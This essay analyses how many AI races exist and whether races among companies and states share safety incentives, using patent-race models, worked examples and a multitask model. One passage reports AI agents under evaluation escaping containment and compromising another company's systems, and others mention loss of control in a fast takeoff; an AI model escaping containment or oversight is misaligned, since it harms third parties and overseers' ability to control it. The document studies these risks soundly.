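# How many AI races there are, and whether they share safety incentives

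## What a race is, and when competition is not one

An AI race is a competition in which companies, governments or research groups try to build or use AI before their rivals do. A firm that sells advertising software, a defence ministry that buys drones and a company that trains the largest language models want different things, face different rivals and work to different timetables, though politicians and journalists mostly speak of a single "AI race". These differences matter for safety because people in a hurry skip precautions. Whether carelessness in advertising is related to carelessness in training the largest models depends on what, if anything, connects the two contests.

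A race is a contest in which the reward depends on arriving before rivals or staying ahead of them. Describing a race means identifying its contestants, its prize and how it ends, if it does. The contestants are companies, states or research groups, and the prize is whatever the winner or leader gains and the others do not. Some races end at a fixed point, such as the grant of a patent. In others, the contestants compete for a lead that keeps moving. Before 1914, for example, Britain and Germany each built battleships with the other's fleet in mind, and no single ship could have ended the contest. Other races have no finish, and contestants win a series of small rewards for being first at each step.

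The remaining part of a race is the rule that ties reward to order of arrival, without which there is only competition. Two bakeries on one street may compete hard, but a customer who wants a good cheap loaf does not care which baker started work first. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) says that competition becomes a race when the first inventor earns a substantial premium, so that payoffs jump with the date of discovery. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) similarly distinguishes research "tournaments", which have winners and losers, from research that gradually lowers a firm's costs.

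In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a single adjustable number to represent how much winning the prize depends on arriving early. At zero, the prize is a lottery that ignores arrival dates, while at very high values the first firm to arrive almost certainly wins. Values in between describe markets where arriving early improves a firm's odds without deciding the outcome, perhaps because buyers are free to move to a newer product.

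### What a bigger prize does to speed and safety

Economists worked out the basic effect of a winner-take-all rule around 1980, with patents in mind. In Loury's model (1979, *Market Structure and Innovation*), each firm pays for its research up front. Spending more brings the expected date of discovery closer, but the actual date is random, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a closely related model in 1980. In Lee and Wilde's model (1980, *Market Structure and Innovation*), firms instead spend as they go, until one of them succeeds.

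That small change reverses one of the conclusions. In Loury's model, an extra rival makes each firm invest less, although the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking. In Lee and Wilde's model, an extra rival makes each firm work harder, so whether more contestants make each one hurry may depend on the model. Vickers shows that a larger prize raises each firm's effort in both models. Loury also finds that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances of winning.

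Vickers measures a firm's incentive to win a race as its profit if it wins minus its profit if it loses. A profitable second place therefore weakens a race, just as a small first prize does.

A race can affect safety when speed and caution draw on the same resources. Safety effort is the time, money, computing power or speed that a contestant gives up to lower the chance or size of harm. A safety shortcut omits some of that effort to finish sooner or sell more. In frontier development, which means building AI models more capable than any that exist, the main shared resource is computing power. Gan points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research all use the same chips.

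For example, suppose two firms have 100 engineers each, and each engineer works on either speed or safety. A firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the two firms' speed engineers. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a patent race between very patient firms reduces to a contest of this kind. Each safety engineer saves the firm $500,000 in recalls, repairs and lawsuits. The winner gets $100 million of a $160 million market and the loser gets the other $60 million, so winning is worth an extra $40 million.

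If each firm has 20 engineers on speed, moving one more from safety raises a firm's chance of winning by about 1.2 percentage points. When the winner gets 40 million more than the loser, that is worth slightly less than the half million it costs, so neither firm does it. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no contestant gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If the same market instead splits 140 million to 20 million, the gap is 120 million and the same move is worth nearly 1.5 million, so both firms move engineers until each has 60 on speed and 40 on safety. In general, if G is the gap between the winner's and loser's shares and c is what one safety engineer saves, each firm puts G ÷ 4c engineers on speed.

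Each firm still wins half the time, but now pays another 20 million for recalls and lawsuits that the 40 missing safety engineers would have prevented.

A contestant's safety incentive is its own gain or loss from one more unit of safety effort. With the larger gap and 20 engineers on speed, the incentive is negative, because moving one of them back to safety saves the firm half a million but forfeits about 1.5 million. The incentive excludes harm to outsiders. If outsiders bore half the damage, a firm would save only a quarter of a million per safety engineer, and it would put 40 engineers on speed even with the 40 million gap.

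The example forces the trade-off because its engineers have only two things to do. A real company can also go faster by accepting lower profits or giving customers worse service. In Gan's calculations, every lab keeps safety at 5 percent of its computing power throughout, and research takes computing power from customers instead. When a head start counts for half as much in winning the prize, research falls from 50 percent of computing power to 8 percent, and the difference goes to customers. A larger gap makes contestants go faster in either case, but how much they cut safety depends on what else they could cut.

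Fudenberg and colleagues do not regard most of the early models as races, because a firm's past research in them has no effect on its present chances, so no firm can pull ahead. Once firms can pull ahead, how hard they compete depends on the distance between them as well as on the prize. Vickers imagines runners who find running painful. One who starts well behind sees little point in the effort, and the leader can then take it easy. Fudenberg and colleagues find that even a tiny head start can drive the follower out if it has no way to leapfrog the leader. If it can leapfrog, firms that are nearly level compete vigorously.

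### Technologies that nobody won

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that most technologies have a prize of this sort. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he says that Thomas Edison, who got rich, perhaps won the "race" for electricity, but that every developed country has electricity today and the balance of power did not change. Alexander reaches much the same conclusion about cars and computers.

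The exceptions Alexander finds are mostly weapons in wartime, above all the atomic bomb. The bomb is a binary technology, because a country without one has only ordinary bombs, not a slightly worse nuclear bomb that destroys half a city. Stealth bombers were different, since America's rivals had planes that were only somewhat less stealthy. Alexander thinks AI is nearly always like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind still has a slightly worse model. He allows one case with a real finish line, a "fast takeoff" in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes insurmountable overnight.

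He then argues that this exception undermines the case for trying to win. In a takeoff that fast, nobody would have time to correct the AI at one level before it reached the next, so the winner would probably lose control of it. He is criticizing the view that AI is too ordinary a technology to raise safety worries, yet one that the West must not delay. A delay would do little harm if AI is ordinary, and the safety worries are serious if it isn't.

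Alexander's argument seems right as a reply to governments, but much less so as a reply to companies. He measures victory by the balance of power between countries, and by that measure no one won a race for electricity. But he also says that Edison, Henry Ford and Steve Jobs got rich, so a technology can be a race for companies without being one for countries.

A race also does not need a decisive finish. In the two-firm example, any gap between winning and losing makes the firms move somewhat faster, even if the loser only ends up with a slightly worse product. The size of the gap depends on how many customers leave and how quickly. Many scenarios also fall between an overnight takeoff and an ordinary technology. Gan uses one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in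 every field. In that scenario, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three without the lead. The 55 percent figure was not measured, and it depends on the value of a head start, which Gan set so that the model's labs would devote half their computing power to research. It still illustrates a contest in which a lead helps considerably but does not guarantee a win.

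### Hurrying when it does not pay

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has a different objection, which would stand even if the prize were enormous. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026), she grants that people are trying to build AI very fast, but questions whether going fast is in their own interest. She compares the situation to a room full of champions playing chess when all the prizes are for checkers. It would be a mistake to call that event a chess tournament, even though everyone is playing chess. She suggests that AI developers may be like cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

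*AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for TIME, contrasts AI development with a classic arms race, in which both sides spend heavily and neither gets ahead, but a side that stops alone will lose. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself rather than either side. Whether a party should rush then depends on factors such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's care protects everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

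The example of the two firms illustrates what she means. If the gap stays at 120 million dollars but each engineer taken off safety costs the firm 3 million instead of half a million, each firm puts 10 engineers on speed in equilibrium instead of 60. If one firm puts 60 on speed anyway, the first engineer the other moves from safety to speed raises its expected prize by about 2 million but costs it 3 million, so its best reply is to move nobody. A firm that matched its rival would look like it was racing, but it would lose money by doing so.

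These two objections apply differently to the atomic bomb, electricity and a chatbot release. Alexander uses the bomb as an example of a race with a real finish, and a state at war had good reason to fear an enemy getting there first. Yet the German project that American scientists feared never came close to a weapon. The United States still benefited from having the bomb in time to use it against Japan, but that benefit depended on finishing before the war ended rather than before a rival. Countries had little to gain from being first with electricity, but inventors and their companies could make fortunes by being first.

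A company that releases a chatbot a month before its competitor gets a month of attention and sales, after which customters can switch. Alexander is right that nobody wins outright, but this is still a race, with a small prize and a lead that keeps changing hands. Grace asks whether such a race rewards haste, which depends on who bears the losses from a faulty release. If the company bears little of them, even a month's sales can justify a shortcut.

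### Acting on a belief

Both objections are about true payoffs, but contestants act on the payoffs they expect. If the two firms both believe the gap is 120 million dollars when it is 40 million, each assigns 60 engineers to speed and wastes 20 million dollars. In the late 1950s, American politicians called for more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

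A mistaken belief about the rival's intentions can do the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. When that risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. But each suspects that its rival may never stop, and if trust is low enough, both race until disaster comes. In the numerical case they plot, this is the only outcome when each firm gives its rival well under a 10 percent chance of being rational rather than the type that never stops. With somewhat more trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin can both be equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

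Some heads of AI companies describe their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These remarks don't commit either company to a pause, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

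So contestants can race even when the reward they are racing for does not exist. Grace's point still holds, because she objects to using the word "race" to excuse imposing large risks on other people and giving up on agreements because rivals supposedly would lose too much by slowing down. Both excuses work only if the contestants are right about the payoffs. If mistaken beliefs are the problem, better information about rivals is an obvious remedy, but Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, faster news of a rival's stop can at first make things worse, because each firm is then tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop.

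## How many AI races there are: the published counts and a way to count

Analysts have counted anywhere from zero to five AI races. Most write about the United States and China, and several are responding to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes a single "race to achieve global dominance". They disagree about some facts, such as how badly China wants the most capable models, but much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

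Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND give the highest count. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), they name five races between the United States and China. One is the race to innovate, which for them means reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Two more are to put AI to use, one in the armed forces and intelligence agencies and the other in the economy at large. Another is to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said the United States is winning that race if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. The last is a "race to the bottom", in which both countries cut corners on safety.

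Kahl and Mitre split the contest because they think the United States could win the sprint for AGI and still lose elsewhere. American companies excel in software, for example, but China leads the world in installing industrial robots. That is a good reason to separate the first four races. The race to the bottom doesn't belong with them because it is a pattern that can appear inside any race. Nobody wins anything by reaching the bottom first, and Kahl and Mitre themselves call it a race to avoid. The two firms in the earlier example were competing for market share, and they raced to the bottom when each moved 40 engineers from safety to speed.

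Listing the pattern as a separate race also makes it harder to see where the danger comes from. Kahl and Mitre put both accidental military escalation and loss of control over a superintelligent system under this heading. Escalation would presumably come from armed forces rushing to adopt AI, and loss of control from companies rushing towards AGI.

Six months later, in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl gave a different list, with four domains: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and military platforms. The new list omits the race to the bottom, combines military and civilian machines, and makes computing power a separate domain. Kahl's main point is that an edge in one domain does not automatically bring an edge in another, so each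 country may end up leading in some.

Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) adds three races to the one for AGI. In the first, Chinese companies compete on efficiency, getting more out of limited chips and memory. Alibaba, for instance, can halve the memory its Qwen models need by storing their numbers less precisely. In the second, companies compete for adoption by giving models away and charging for support. The third is to integrate AI into physical products, such as robotaxis, delivery drones and phones that can operate apps for their owners.

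Computing power and efficiency are odd things to find in a list of races, because contestants mostly want them in order to win something else. Chan explains the Chinese interest in efficiency partly by American export controls, which make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match their American rivals on computing power. For a lab that wants to build the most capable model, a cheaper way to train is a means to that end, not a separate race. But some customers buy on price, and the company that cuts its costs first has an advantage with them. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman describes American companies that feel uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

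### Counts by contestant and by rules

Niall Ferguson and Johannes Späth both count two races, but different ones. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees one race among around five companies ("perhaps just two") and another between two superpowers. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, counts only races between states. In the first, the United States and China compete for the best models, and he thinks being second is a loss that grows with time. In the second, every other country competes over the terms on which it depends on American or Chinese technology, and over how well its institutions use the technology they can get.

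Späth considers the contest among the other countries much more forgiving, because free models catch up with the best ones within three to six months. Developers achieve much of this by distillation, training one model on another's answers. A country that wants AI for logistics or battlefield targeting can wait and adapt a free model. If arriving early matters so little, the contest is closer to ordinary competition than to a race. Späth warns, though, that the quick catch-up is a recent pattern that may not last. If the leading labs learned to prevent distillation, countries that had relied on free models would be stranded, and an early start would matter much more.

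Each count omits contestants that the other includes. Späth counts only states, yet reports that private companies own 80 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and all the relevant frontier models. Ferguson omits all countries other than the two superpowers.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society sorts competition into four kinds by its rules: a simple race to a benchmark, with one winner; an arms race, in which secrecy and denial dominate; an innovation race, with many rounds and many winners; and a platform race, which never ends and goes best for whoever has the most widely used ecosystem. Because his list counts kinds of contest, it doesn't conflict with Kahl and Mitre's five. The same two rivals can also be in more than one kind of contest. Graylin compares the commercial side of the US–China rivalry to a stag hunt, in which two hunters do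 best by cooperating but either can settle for catching hares alone. He compares the national security side to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to defect whatever the other does. He thinks both sides would gain from talking in either case, but the temptation to break an agreement is much stronger in a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) count no AI races. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, but a race does not need one. Their stronger argument is that a lead is worth less if what leaks out helps rivals catch up. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first "reasoning" model, but the model's release in September 2024 was enough to show competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Like Scott Alexander's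 argument, though, this one applies better to countries than to companies, which can profit from even a short lead.

Other analysts count one race. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed a list of AI risks. One of the risks, "competitive dynamics", covers both AI developers and "state-like actors" that race for strategic or economic advantage. One anonymous expert blamed competition for chatbots that tell users whatever keeps them engaged, and linked this to suicides. The category therefore includes both a company that wants people to keep chatting and a government that wants a military advantage.

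JPMorganChase treats the US–China rivalry as one contest with seven dimensions, among them hardware, models, energy and finance. Results in the separate dimensions therefore count toward one overall result. Kahl and Mitre lean toward the same view when they warn that the United States could win the race to the frontier "only to lose the broader contest". Combining the dimensions makes sense for a government, which has an interest in all of them. A company that sells chatbots may get cheaper electricity if its country builds more power stations than China, but it gains nothing else.

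### Objections to splitting

Many writers who divide the AI race into several races also claim that the United States and China are running different ones. Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, suggests that the United States assumes a neck-and-neck race with China, while China may be "on an entirely different course", integrating AI into its factories. Graylin says much the same and adds that competitors with different goals are not in a race.

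CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that China has given up on AGI. It says China is pursuing both at once, with state support and by several routes: large language models, AI modelled on the brain, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns from the physical world through robots and vehicles. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* also describes Chinese work that aims beyond near-term economic benefits. The Wire China, by contrast, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's top leaders have yet to make it a national priority.

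Part of this disagreement comes from treating China as one contestant. Chan notes that people discuss AGI less in China than in the United States, but that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, do discuss it. Some Chinese companies could therefore be racing for AGI even if the government's main aim is to modernize factories. The CSET and Wire China accounts still conflict on what the government wants, and neither is conclusive.

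If CSET is right, it is wrong to say that the United States is in one race and China in another. There could still be more than one race, since a country can enter two. Embodied AI makes the races harder to count. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes robots, drones and vehicles as a route to AGI, and many leading Chinese scientists think it is the most likely one. If they are right, a company that puts a robot into a factory earns money from the factory's owner and also collects experience that could help it build a more general AI. Chan's race for physical integration would then be partly a race for AGI. If language models turn out to be the better route, the two races remain mostly separate.

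CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* raises a different problem: nobody can say who is ahead in adoption, because estimates conflict. In a July 2024 survey by SAS and Coleman Parkes, 83 percent of Chinese organizations were using generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. In March 2025, McKinsey found the two about level, at 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. By November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States, although China had 2.6 times as many users.

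A race doesn't need an official score. A factory that uses AI to cut its costs benefits whether or not anyone surveys it. But the contradiction suggests that "adoption" is too broad to be one race. SAS and McKinsey asked about organizations, Microsoft counted people, and even within the SAS survey the Americans were slightly ahead on "fully implementing" AI in their business. *From the firm- to the application-level*, a November 2026 paper, offers a related explanation as one possibility among others. Most firms use AI in several ways at once, and a survey that asks each firm one question merges them into one answer. The robot figures fit this explanation well, because they concern one application and show a clear leader. In 2024, Chinese factories had just over 2 million robots at work, more than five times as many as American ones.

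CSIS also points out that the two countries depend on each other. Airbnb, an American company, runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen model, and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American stock exchanges. CSIS concludes that the question is whether either country can finish without the other. The Airbnb case shows why Kahl and Mitre were right to count two of their races separately. When Airbnb adopts Qwen, the United States advances in the race to use AI across its economy, while China advances in the race to supply the world with AI.

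### Counting by application, contestant and timescale

The published counts differ in three ways. Kahl and Mitre divide races mainly by what people use the AI for. Ferguson and Späth divide them by contestant. Graylin's simple race and platform race differ partly in how long they go on. A count that uses all three would group contests by what the AI is for, who is competing, and how soon arriving early brings a benefit. Frontier development needs its own entry because it serves many applications at once.

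Such a count could be split forever, since a chatbot that helps with homework and one that plans holidays are different applications. One way to limit this is to count two contests separately only if the same delay would make a contestant lose a different prize, or a very different amount, in each. If homework and holiday planning come in one subscription, a developer that releases either feature late loses the same subscribers, so there is no reason to split them.

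Anthropic is a good test case because it trains frontier models and sells its chatbot Claude to the public. Späth reports that Claude also powered the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. The table lists the races that such a company takes part in.

| What the AI is for | Race among companies | Race among states |
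|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and coding tools | Subscribers and business customers; weeks to months | Share of the world that uses the country's technology; years |
| Military planning | Contracts with a defence ministry; a year or more | Advantage over rival armed forces; no fixed end |
| Frontier development | The best model of the moment; weeks to months. AI that can do AI research; perhaps years | National lead in the most capable AI; years |

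That makes seven races, four between companies and three between states. The company competes in the first four and is a supplier in the other three, where the prize goes to its government. Frontier development counts as two of the company races because the same rivals compete for two prizes. A lab can lose the top spot this month and still be first to build an AI that speeds up all its later research.

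Suppose the company's safety staff ask for two more months to test a new model. Graylin cites 2025 data from Cursor, a tool for programmers, in which the most used model changed nearly every month. In a market like that, a model released two months late could miss its whole period as the most used. The army might not notice the delay, since American certification for national security work can take more than 12 months. Graylin also relays reports that the planners of the Iran operation used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If the extra tests run while the army does its own checks, they add no delay for the company.

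In the longer race at the frontier, how much the tests slow a company down depends on who may use the model during testing. If the company's own researchers can already use it to build the next one, a late public release slows them very little. If the tests have to come before anyone uses the model, the next one may also come two months later.

The difference between companies and states is just as large. A two-month delay at Anthropic could send its customers to OpenAI or Google, but those companies are also American, so the American position would hardly change. Froman doubts that even a six-month lead in reaching AGI would put a country in a categorically different situation. A company that refuses to wait because its country must not lose is therefore using its government's reason to justify its own decision, and that reason may not apply.

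The count of seven also has a weakness, because it assumes that what happens in one race doesn't affect the others. The company in the example may well use one model for everything. If it cuts tests short to release a chatbot on time, and the army later receives the same model, the army's version will lack those tests too. This is a spillover, in which a change in safety effort in one race causes a change in another. If the spillover is strong enough, the races count as one for judging how safe the army's model is, though they remain separate for predicting which company will get the army's contract.

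Ferguson proposes a spillover of this kind between his two races, arguing that less "breakneck competition" between the superpowers would reduce the need for "mafia-like behavior" by American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* offers some evidence of a link. It recounts how technology companies used the race with China to resist regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. An agreement between the two governments would take away that argument, but labs in both countries would still have domestic rivals. Graylin describes Chinese labs as competing with each other to survive far more than they work together against the United States. So Ferguson's two races look connected, but ending one probably would not end the other.

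The number of races to count therefore depends on the purpose of the count. A single category worked well enough for the 272 experts who assessed AI risks, because an unsafe model can do the same damage no matter who rushed to release it. It is less useful for choosing a remedy. One of the experts suggested that governments help competing developers share incident reports. That might work among companies that sell chatbots, but armed forces have strong reasons to keep their failures secret from rivals.

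## What it means for two races to share a safety incentive

Suppose a government persuades chatbot companies to share incident reports, and their chatbots become safer. Whether frontier development also becomes safer depends on how the two races are connected. They have a common hazard if one accident would hurt contestants in both, and a common pressure if both reward haste, each for its own reasons. There is a spillover if a change in safety effort in one race changes safety effort in the other. Making chatbots safer would make frontier development safer only through a spillover, but people who speak of "the AI race" often argue as if a common hazard or a common pressure were enough.

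### Common hazard

Two races share a hazard if a single accident would hurt contestants in both, whoever caused it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems. A similar accident could shut down an advertising software firm that has nothing to do with frontier development. Anthropic's prospectus for investors describes much larger accidents and warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The victims, including firms in other races, would then bear much of the loss.

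But the risk of being harmed by an accident gives a firm a reason to be careful only if its own care makes the accident less likely. The advertising firm could double its testing without making an accident at OpenAI any less likely, so its stake in frontier safety gives it no incentive to be careful.

Even a frontier lab, which can change the odds of a catastrophe, takes into account only part of the danger it creates. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. Suppose three labs each stand to gain $100 billion, and one of them speeds up in a way that makes catastrophe one percentage point more likely. The expected loss across the three labs is $3 billion, but the lab that sped up considers only its own $1 billion.

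In Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario, the three racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the pace that would be best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. These figures rest on assumed risks, but the model also separates two causes of the haste: the labs compete for a prize, and each ignores the others' losses. Removing the competition alone would close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. It would close less if each lab were first made to count the others' losses, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. The labs share the same hazard in every case, but their speed depends heavily on the prize.

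A shared hazard can lead firms either to race or to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that risk a shared disaster and can pause and resume while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger arises when the better of their two AIs gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back. At risks in between, either can happen. Whether two contestants hold back therefore depends on how likely they think the disaster is and what they would give up by waiting, as well as on whether both would suffer from it.

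### Common pressure

Two races have a common pressure if firms in each would still gain from haste without the other race. In the earlier example, a gap of $120 million between winning and losing led each of two firms to put 60 of its 100 engineers on speed. If two advertising firms also race, and the gap and the saving from each safety engineer are both a tenth as large for them, each also puts 60 engineers on speed, because the smaller cost of carelessness balances the smaller prize. If the advertising firms then merged and moved everyone to safety, the first two firms would have no reason to change.

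Industries with little connection to each other show similar patterns. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found production pressure and related problems in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. After Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing modified its old 737 because doing so was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after several delays. Both organizations were in a hurry, but there is little reason to think NASA's haste caused Boeing's.

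In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Companies can fall behind and respond to rivals both in a race to sell chatbots and in a race to build the best model, so the result makes a common pressure more plausible. It does not show whether someone who takes risks in one race becomes more likely to take them in another.

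*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that market competition failed to stop the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content, and that the same could happen with artificial general intelligence. This may well be right, but it is an argument by analogy, and it would be just as strong if the companies behind those algorithms had never built a frontier model. It therefore gives no reason to expect safer social media to lead to safer frontier models. Google and Meta do both kinds of work, so there could also be a spillover, but that would take a separate argument.

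### The argument for a spillover

Testing for a spillover requires a change that directly affects only one of the races. Suppose a court holds companies liable for bad advice from their shopping assistants, and companies doing frontier development then test their next models more thoroughly too. That would be evidence of a spillover, provided nothing else at the time explains the extra testing. If safety effort instead falls in both races after investors start demanding quicker profits, the investors' demands may have directly caused the fall in each.

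The direction matters too. In the earlier case of a company that rushed a chatbot and later supplied the same model to the army, carelessness spread from one application to another. To show that application races make frontier development less safe, carelessness has to travel back to the people who build the next model. The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. Contestants take safety shortcuts in application races.
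2. The same companies, models, staff or rivals also take part in frontier development.
3. A shortcut in an application lowers the return to safety effort at the frontier.
4. Nothing offsets this loss.

If all four hold, shortcuts in applications reduce safety effort at the frontier.

If competition makes contestants more careful in some application, the claim that they take shortcuts is false there. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. For example, an airline wants a chatbot that doesn't invent refund rules. The paper also argues that frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. If it is right about both, a frontier company could be careful with its products and still neglect that research, and the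 neglect would need some other explanation.

Overlap is easier to check. A firm that trains its own small model to read X-rays, with its own staff and no rivals among the frontier labs, would be a counterexample to the second premise. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model, is a less clear case. If Airbnb skips a safety check on its customer service, Qwen stays the same and Alibaba may never hear about it. So a spillover requires some overlap, but overlap alone isn't enough.

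Refuting the claim about returns would require showing that, after a lab takes a shortcut in an application, another unit of safety effort at the frontier is worth at least as much to the lab as before. The claim is the least obvious of the four premises, because a lab that saves effort in one place may have more to use elsewhere.

Even if the return falls, a law or an audit could keep safety effort at the frontier from falling with it. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. An audit that required minimum testing on every new model would stop shortcuts elsewhere from pushing a lab below that minimum. But the accord has no penalties, as Gan notes, so it is a weak reason to reject the fourth premise. More safety effort also would not make up for speed. In Gan's scenario,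 if every lab spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent.

An offset is less likely between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond a state's borders. Fear of disaster could still hold governments back, much as it does the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is high.

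### A lab with two safety tasks

Economists who study employment have a simple way to work out whether less effort on one task means less on another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider teachers who should teach both basic skills and higher-order thinking, and assume that tests can measure only the basic skills. A bonus for test scores makes teachers work harder on basic skills. They put less into higher-order thinking if the two tasks compete for their effort, but the bonus can help both if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other.

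The same reasoning applies to a lab that chooses how much safety effort to put into an application, x, and into frontier development, y. Each unit of x brings the lab a benefit a, perhaps through fewer complaints and lawsuits, and each unit of y brings it a benefit f. The lab chooses x and y to maximise

ax + fy − (x² + y²)/2 − gxy

Because of the squared terms, each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, is how much one unit of effort on the application raises the cost of the next unit at the frontier, and vice versa. The two efforts compete when g is positive, and each lowers the cost of the other when g is negative.

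The lab adds effort until another unit brings no net gain, so a = x + gy and f = y + gx. Solving these gives x = (a − gf)/(1 − g²) and y = (f − ga)/(1 − g²).

Suppose customers begin to care more about getting the application early than about its faults, so that a falls from 1 to 0.5. In the frontier race, f stays at 1.

| How the two efforts interact | Application safety, x | Frontier safety, y |
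|---|---|---|
| Not at all (g = 0) | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| Each makes the other cheaper (g = −0.5) | 2 → 1.33 | 2 → 1.67 |
| They compete for one budget (g = 0.5) | 0.67 → 0 | 0.67 → 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the premise about returns can hold, fail or be the opposite of what happens. The lab cuts application safety in every row, but frontier safety falls only where the two efforts support each other. Where they compete, frontier safety rises by half. The lab in the last row still does less safety work overall, and once it has no application safety left to cut, a further fall in *a* doesn't change its frontier safety.

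Read in reverse, the last row shows how penalties for faulty chatbots can reduce frontier safety. If a government fines companies for faulty chatbots and so raises a from 0.5 to 1, the lab moves effort to its chatbot and frontier safety falls from 1 to 0.67. To prevent that, the government would also have to raise f to 1.25, for example by making labs liable for accidents with unreleased models.

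As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving competing tasks to different people. For a lab, that could mean a safety budget that product teams cannot draw on. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Keeping a pledge like that would move g closer to zero.

### A realistic case for each sign

Safety efforts probably compete because they draw on the same computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and its own use. Anthropic also states that demand for this pool has historically exceeded supply. A chip that is checking a shopping assistant's answers cannot test the next model for dangerous abilities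 at the same time, so g is positive.

The effect may be small, however. Safety research gets only a small share of computing power in Gan's scenario, so a lab that stopped checking its shopping assistant would probably use most of the freed chips for customers or for training. The two efforts might compete more for skilled safety staff, who are harder to move to other work.

The opposite case arises when a lab uses its own products. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that if those models misbehave inside the company, this "could undermine that work", as Nolan reports. Suppose a lab trains its chatbot to admit mistakes because paying customers want that. Its safety researchers then have a more dependable assistant and get more done in each hour they spend on the next model.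 If the lab skips this training, they have to check more of the assistant's work by hand. Here g is negative, and a shortcut in the product does add to the work of frontier safety.

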